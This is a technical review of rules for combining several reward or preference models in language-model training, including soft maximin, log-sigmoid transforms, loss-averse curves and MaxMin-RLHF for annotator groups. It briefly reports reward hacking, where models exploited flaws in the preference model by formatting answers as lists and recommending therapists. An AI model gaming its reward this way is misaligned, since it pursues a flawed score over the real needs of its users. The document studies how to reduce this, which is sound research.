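Separate preference models worked better than a single one. Crowdworkers who chatted with two versions of Llama-2-7B clearly preferred the one trained on the weighted sum of principles. GPT-4-Turbo also rated the models trained on separate principles higher at all five model sizes it judged, though the margin shrank as the models grew.

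Williams compared the rules by training GPT-2-medium with each and having GPT-4-Turbo choose between single answers. Every rule beat the single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. The rules were also about equally good at predicting which answers people had preferred. Williams suggests that the benefit comes from splitting preferences into principles, not from the rule used to recombine them.

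### Why the rules may have tied

If one answer is better than another on every principle, any sensible rule ranks it higher. Rules give different rankings only when principles conflict, and Williams found that some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated. A general set of prompts therefore contains many comparisons where the rules give the same ranking.

GPT-4-Turbo also judged only which answer was better overall, not whether either had the kind of unacceptable flaw that a cautious rule is meant to prevent. A rule that prevented a few terrible answers would barely have changed the win rate. A test of overall preference will also make a rule look worse if it guards against a flaw people like, even when the rule does exactly what the designer wants. The sycophancy model, for example, was the only one to receive a negative weight in the fitted sum, because people had tended to prefer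 the more sycophantic answers. Setting its weight to zero made the combined score slightly worse at predicting their choices.

GPT-2-medium is also very small, with about a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-2-7B. It may write so poorly that the same improvements raise most of the scores at once. A single answer is a short test, because language models in the BioBlue experiments often balanced their goals for ten steps or more before they stopped doing so.

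Another problem is that a preference model learns only the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores leaves its predictions unchanged. The weighted sum still ranks the answers the same way after such a shift, but the minimum may come from a different principle, and Williams's formulas do not correct for this. Which principle counted as "worst" may therefore have depended partly on arbitrary offsets from training. The geometric mean also needs positive scores, which a preference model does not guarantee.

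The tie is therefore weak evidence that the rules are equivalent, and stronger evidence that a designer who measures only overall preference won't notice which rule is in use.

### Rules that penalise improvement

Williams requires every rule to be monotone, so that improving one score never moves the total in the wrong direction. Two of the seven rules break this requirement. One is soft max-min, which Williams defines as an average weighted towards the low scores, with a temperature T:

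f = Σ Rᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−Rᵢ/T)

This is Skalse and Abate's version of soft maximin, with T in place of 1/β. The other rule penalises disagreement by taking the mean of the scores and subtracting λ times their variance. The table shows what happens when one principle's score stays at 0 and the other's rises from 1 to 5.

| Rule | (0, 1) | (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
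| Williams's soft max-min, T = 1 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Mean minus variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.63 |
| Exponential soft maximin, β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

In soft max-min, if wⱼ is the weight on score Rⱼ, a small improvement in Rⱼ changes the total at a rate of

wⱼ[1 − (Rⱼ − f)/T]

This is negative whenever Rⱼ is more than T above the total. With one score at 0 and T = 1, the total peaks at 0.28 when the other score reaches about 1.28, then falls back towards 0 as that score keeps rising. Training a language model this way therefore rewards it for lowering its highest score when that score is past the peak.

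But the incentive is weak. In this example, an extra point on the higher score never lowers the total by more than about 0.1, while at (0, 5) the total rises at a rate of about 1 as the lower score improves. The flaw probably didn't determine the result of Williams's comparison. The variance penalty is more dangerous because it grows with the square of the gap. At (0, 5), the total falls at a rate of 0.75 as the higher score improves, and that rate increases as the gap widens.

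The exponential rule never penalises an improvement, but it is closely related to the variance penalty, because for scores that are close together

M_β ≈ mean − (β/2) × variance

This explains why the last two rules in the table agree at (0, 1). The approximation breaks down at (0, 5), where the exponential rule raises the score slightly for the improvement, while the variance penalty subtracts a large amount.

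### Flattening the gains

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curve from a definition of success. They call an answer good on some principle if an annotator would prefer it to a reference answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this depends only on how far the answer's score r is above the reference score r_ref. Their transformed score is the logarithm of that probability, called the *log-sigmoid*:

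u = −ln(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

The logarithm follows from how RLHF works. Training with a drift penalty of strength γ ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(u/γ). If u is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good and γ is 1, this factor equals that chance. If judgements on different principles are independent for a given answer, the chance that it is good on every principle is the product of the separate chances, and the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of that product.

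In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two principles, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The plain sum of the original scores is the same for both, but the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of about 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

Far above the reference, u is close to −exp(−(r − r_ref)), which is the MORE curve, so further gains hardly count. Far below it, u is close to the straight line r − r_ref. This shape keeps a failing principle from being outweighed by one that is already doing well, but it hardly distinguishes between principles that are both failing. Scores of (−10, −2) and (−6, −6) relative to the reference total −12.13 and −12.00, whereas ELA would rate the second pair far higher. But a single very low score cannot determine the decision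 as it can under ELA and SFELLA, because a point on one principle never counts for more than a point on another that is far below its reference.

The reference answer also supplies a zero point, which the raw scores lack. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference, which is similar to the "do nothing" baseline that Smith and colleagues wanted. In the tests of helpfulness alone, Wang's group sampled 64 answers to each prompt and set the reference so that about 85% of answers fell below it.

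They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Two separate judges found that, even with a single principle, the transformed score gave better results than the raw one at every level of drift from the original model. It also reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the preference model. Models trained on raw scores learned to format answers as lists and to recommend seeing a therapist or lawyer, and the transformation made both much less common. Smith and colleagues had suggested that flattening the gains might have this benefit but hadn't tested it.

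In the test with both principles, an answer counted as a win if it beat the original model's median scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the transformed sum produced wins more often than training on the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed sum also produced wins more often when Wang and colleagues skipped the training and used the sums to pick the highest-scoring of up to 191 answers from the original model. Picking answers this way leaves little opportunity for reward hacking, so the advantage probably came from the better balance between principles.

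This result need not contradict Williams's, because the two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it does well on both principles, which is what their rule aims for, while Williams asked for an overall verdict. Wang and colleagues' test is more relevant to a designer who cares about failures on individual principles.

The choice of reference matters as much as the shape of the curve. When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness with the log-sigmoid but used 0 as the reference for every prompt, the results were worse than with the raw scores. Probabilities of this kind also measure only how reliably people prefer one answer to another, not how much the difference matters to them. An answer with a spelling mistake and an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug might both lose to a correct answer 99% of the time.

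### A straight penalty for harm

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. Above a threshold τ, gains flatten out. Below it, losses follow a straight line with slope b. The version that worked best in their search had τ = 0 and b = 2:

f(r) = ln(1 + r) if r > 0
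f(r) = 2r if r ≤ 0

The formula for gains is the same as SFELLA's, but the formula for losses is much milder. The slope doubles at zero, similar to the kink in Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choices.

| Score relative to zero or reference | ELA | SFELLA | Log-sigmoid | Maura-Rivero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −147.41 | −147.41 | −5.01 | −10.00 |
| −1 | −1.72 | −1.72 | −1.31 | −2.00 |
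| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.79 | −0.01 | 1.79 |

They applied the curve only to the harmlessness score, added the ordinary helpfulness score, and trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the total. A larger model then compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The paper also reports an average of 0.61 on harmlessness with ties counted as half, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties. The new model therefore won only about a third of all the harmlessness comparisons and lost about a ninth.

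Replacing the logarithm with a straight line of slope 1 changed the results only a little, so most of the improvement must have come from the steeper penalty for harm. But the comparison was with an equal-weight sum, and a sum that gave harmlessness twice the weight might have done as well. The same doubt applied to the bottle and door tasks, where a better choice of weight removed the threshold's advantage. Reducing the penalty's slope from 2 to 1 produced a model that often avoided answering and so was much less helpful. This is odd, because a milder penalty for harm should, if anything, make evasive answers less common. Chance differences in training may be involved.

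### Rules in current training methods

The weighted sum is still the usual choice, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls it the dominant practical workaround. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several alternatives, including Chebyshev scalarisation and weights that change during training, but most of these also reduce the rewards to one number. In *STAGE* (2026), one baseline has a large language model score answers on 15 criteria, each weighted 1/15. If the scores run from 1 to 5, a drop from 5 to 1 on safety can be offset by a one-point gain on each of four other criteria.

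Even equal weights may not give principles equal influence. Many developers now train with the GRPO algorithm, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that, with several rewards, GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. If scores for length typically vary by 10 points and scores for accuracy by 1, the total depends mostly on length. Normalising each reward by its own variation corrects this, and the paper reports that it prevented reward hacking in tests on translation and instruction following.

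*RVPO* (2026) combines this correction with the exponential soft maximin formula. For each principle, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies M_β to the standardised scores, calling β the "risk coefficient". All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constants that could have distorted Williams's minimum.

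But the zero point is now the group's average score rather than the score of an acceptable answer. If every answer in the group is dangerous, the least dangerous still gets a good score for safety. If all are almost equally safe, a trivial difference counts as much as a serious one would on another prompt. Normalising each moral decision separately had the same drawback. A fixed reference answer, as in Wang and colleagues' method, avoids it, but the designer must decide what is good enough.

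Another option is the geometric mean. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses it when every property can be scored between 0 and 1. The smooth minimum also accepts negative scores, but with a high β the model is trained almost entirely on the weakest property.

These methods make it easier to use a loss-averse rule in ordinary training. It is still uncertain whether the choice of rule matters for the most capable models. Williams compared the rules on GPT-2-medium, and the clearest result since then comes from a model with 2 billion parameters. Both models are very small by 2026 standards.

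### One reward model for two groups

Conflicting objectives can come from disagreement among annotators as well as from multiple principles. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examines a single reward model trained on choices from two groups with different preferences. The model that best fits the pooled choices predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. Suppose the majority picks a long answer over a short one 90% of the time, and the minority does so 10% of the time. If the majority supplies 80% of the comparisons, the reward model predicts that the long answer will be picked 74% of the time. It therefore gives the long answer a higher score, and the language model learns to write long answers for everyone.

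Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. They also tested a reward model on two groups. When the groups were equal in size, it correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

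Their method infers the groups from the choices:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the process converges.

At each step of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

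The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from three pairs of groups. After four rounds, the method had assigned every user to the right group. This was an easy case, because the experimenters had created two distinct groups and set the number of reward models to two. Real people differ by degrees and in many ways. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

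| Pair of groups | Result for | MaxMin | One reward model, groups 1:1 | One reward model, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| First | Average of both | 58.8% | 54.0% | 50.1% |
| Second | Minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Second | Average of both | 55.3% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Third | Minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |
| Third | Average of both | 56.7% | 54.2% | 50.5% |

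With MaxMin, the minority gained 10 to 15 points over a reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture, and the average rose by 5 to 9. The majority also did slightly better. However, the MaxMin models appear to have learned from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the minority gained 2 to 8 points and the average rose by 1 to 5. The test had only 50 prompts, too few to be confident about differences of a few points.

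The objective is also less protective than the word "maximin" suggests. It takes the lowest of the groups' *average* rewards, so it follows SER. A model could please one group on half the prompts and the other group on the rest, and still score well. The groups' reward models, like those for principles, also have arbitrary zero points. If one group's scores all happened to be 5 points lower, the algorithm might train for that group alone, no matter how satisfied its members were.

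### When the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as the standard method for fairness between groups, but finds that it does badly when a minority supplies little data, which is when the minority most needs protection. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, so the bound on each model's error depends on how many comparisons its group supplies. If the minority supplies 1% of the data, the main part of that bound is ten times as large as it would be if the model learned from all the data.

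Their alternative assumes the groups have something in common, so the reward models share a layer that learns from everyone's comparisons, and only the final weights differ between groups. They tested it with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true preferences gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

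| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Mukherjee and colleagues say that the shared layer consistently outperforms MaxMin, but in mathematics MaxMin does better once the minority reaches 15%. This would make sense if sharing helps a group that has little data and holds back one that has enough. Chance may also account for some of the differences, because MaxMin's results in mathematics are erratic, with a better score when the minority is 1% than when it is 5%.

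The results qualify the 2024 findings but don't overturn them. Maximin still directs training towards the group with the lowest estimated reward, but if the estimate is inaccurate, the language model learns to satisfy preferences that the group doesn't have.

### Robust training and whom to ask

Group-robust methods do without separate reward models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly until it predicts the annotators' choices well. The survey *RLHF* (2025) gives the objective, which, apart from a penalty for drift, is

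minimise over models the maximum over weights of Σ w_g L_g

Here L_g is the average error in predicting group g's choices, and the weights w_g add up to 1. During training, the weights shift towards the groups with the largest errors. Park and colleagues' traffic-light method also searches for the least favourable weights.

Using prediction error avoids the problem of arbitrary zero points, but groups whose members disagree are harder to predict. If a group splits evenly over every pair of answers, no model can reduce its error on that group below 0.69, while the error can fall to 0.33 for a group that agrees 90% of the time. The algorithm may therefore keep concentrating on the divided group even when the error there can't fall any further.

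*APPA* (2026) objects that MaxMin-RLHF discards the contributions of every group except the worst-off. Its method gives each group some weight at every step, as soft maximin would, and the paper reports better results for both the average and the worst-off group.

Nash welfare is another option. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and others learned a separate reward for each party in 2024 and used these rewards to train a collective policy under utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives. A Nash objective needs a zero point for each party, which could be the score of a reference answer.

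*Who Should We Listen to More?* applies a welfare function earlier, when developers decide whose feedback to collect. Its method measures how well the data represent each type of user and directs further questions to where they will improve overall welfare. This addresses the data shortage that Mukherjee and colleagues identified. However, the paper's guarantee covers only the estimated objective, so poor estimates could still send the questions to the wrong people.

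People also weigh principles differently, so a complete method would have to handle principles and groups together. Vamplew and colleagues outlined one in 2024. Each person has a utility function over the principles, and a rule such as the generalised Gini then combines people's utilities. This order keeps each person's scores separate. They knew of no existing system that worked this way, but they considered the PRISM dataset an important step towards one because it records who gave each rating, how the answer scored on several attributes and how much that person cares about each attribute. However, all of PRISM's conversations are in English, and its participants were online workers.
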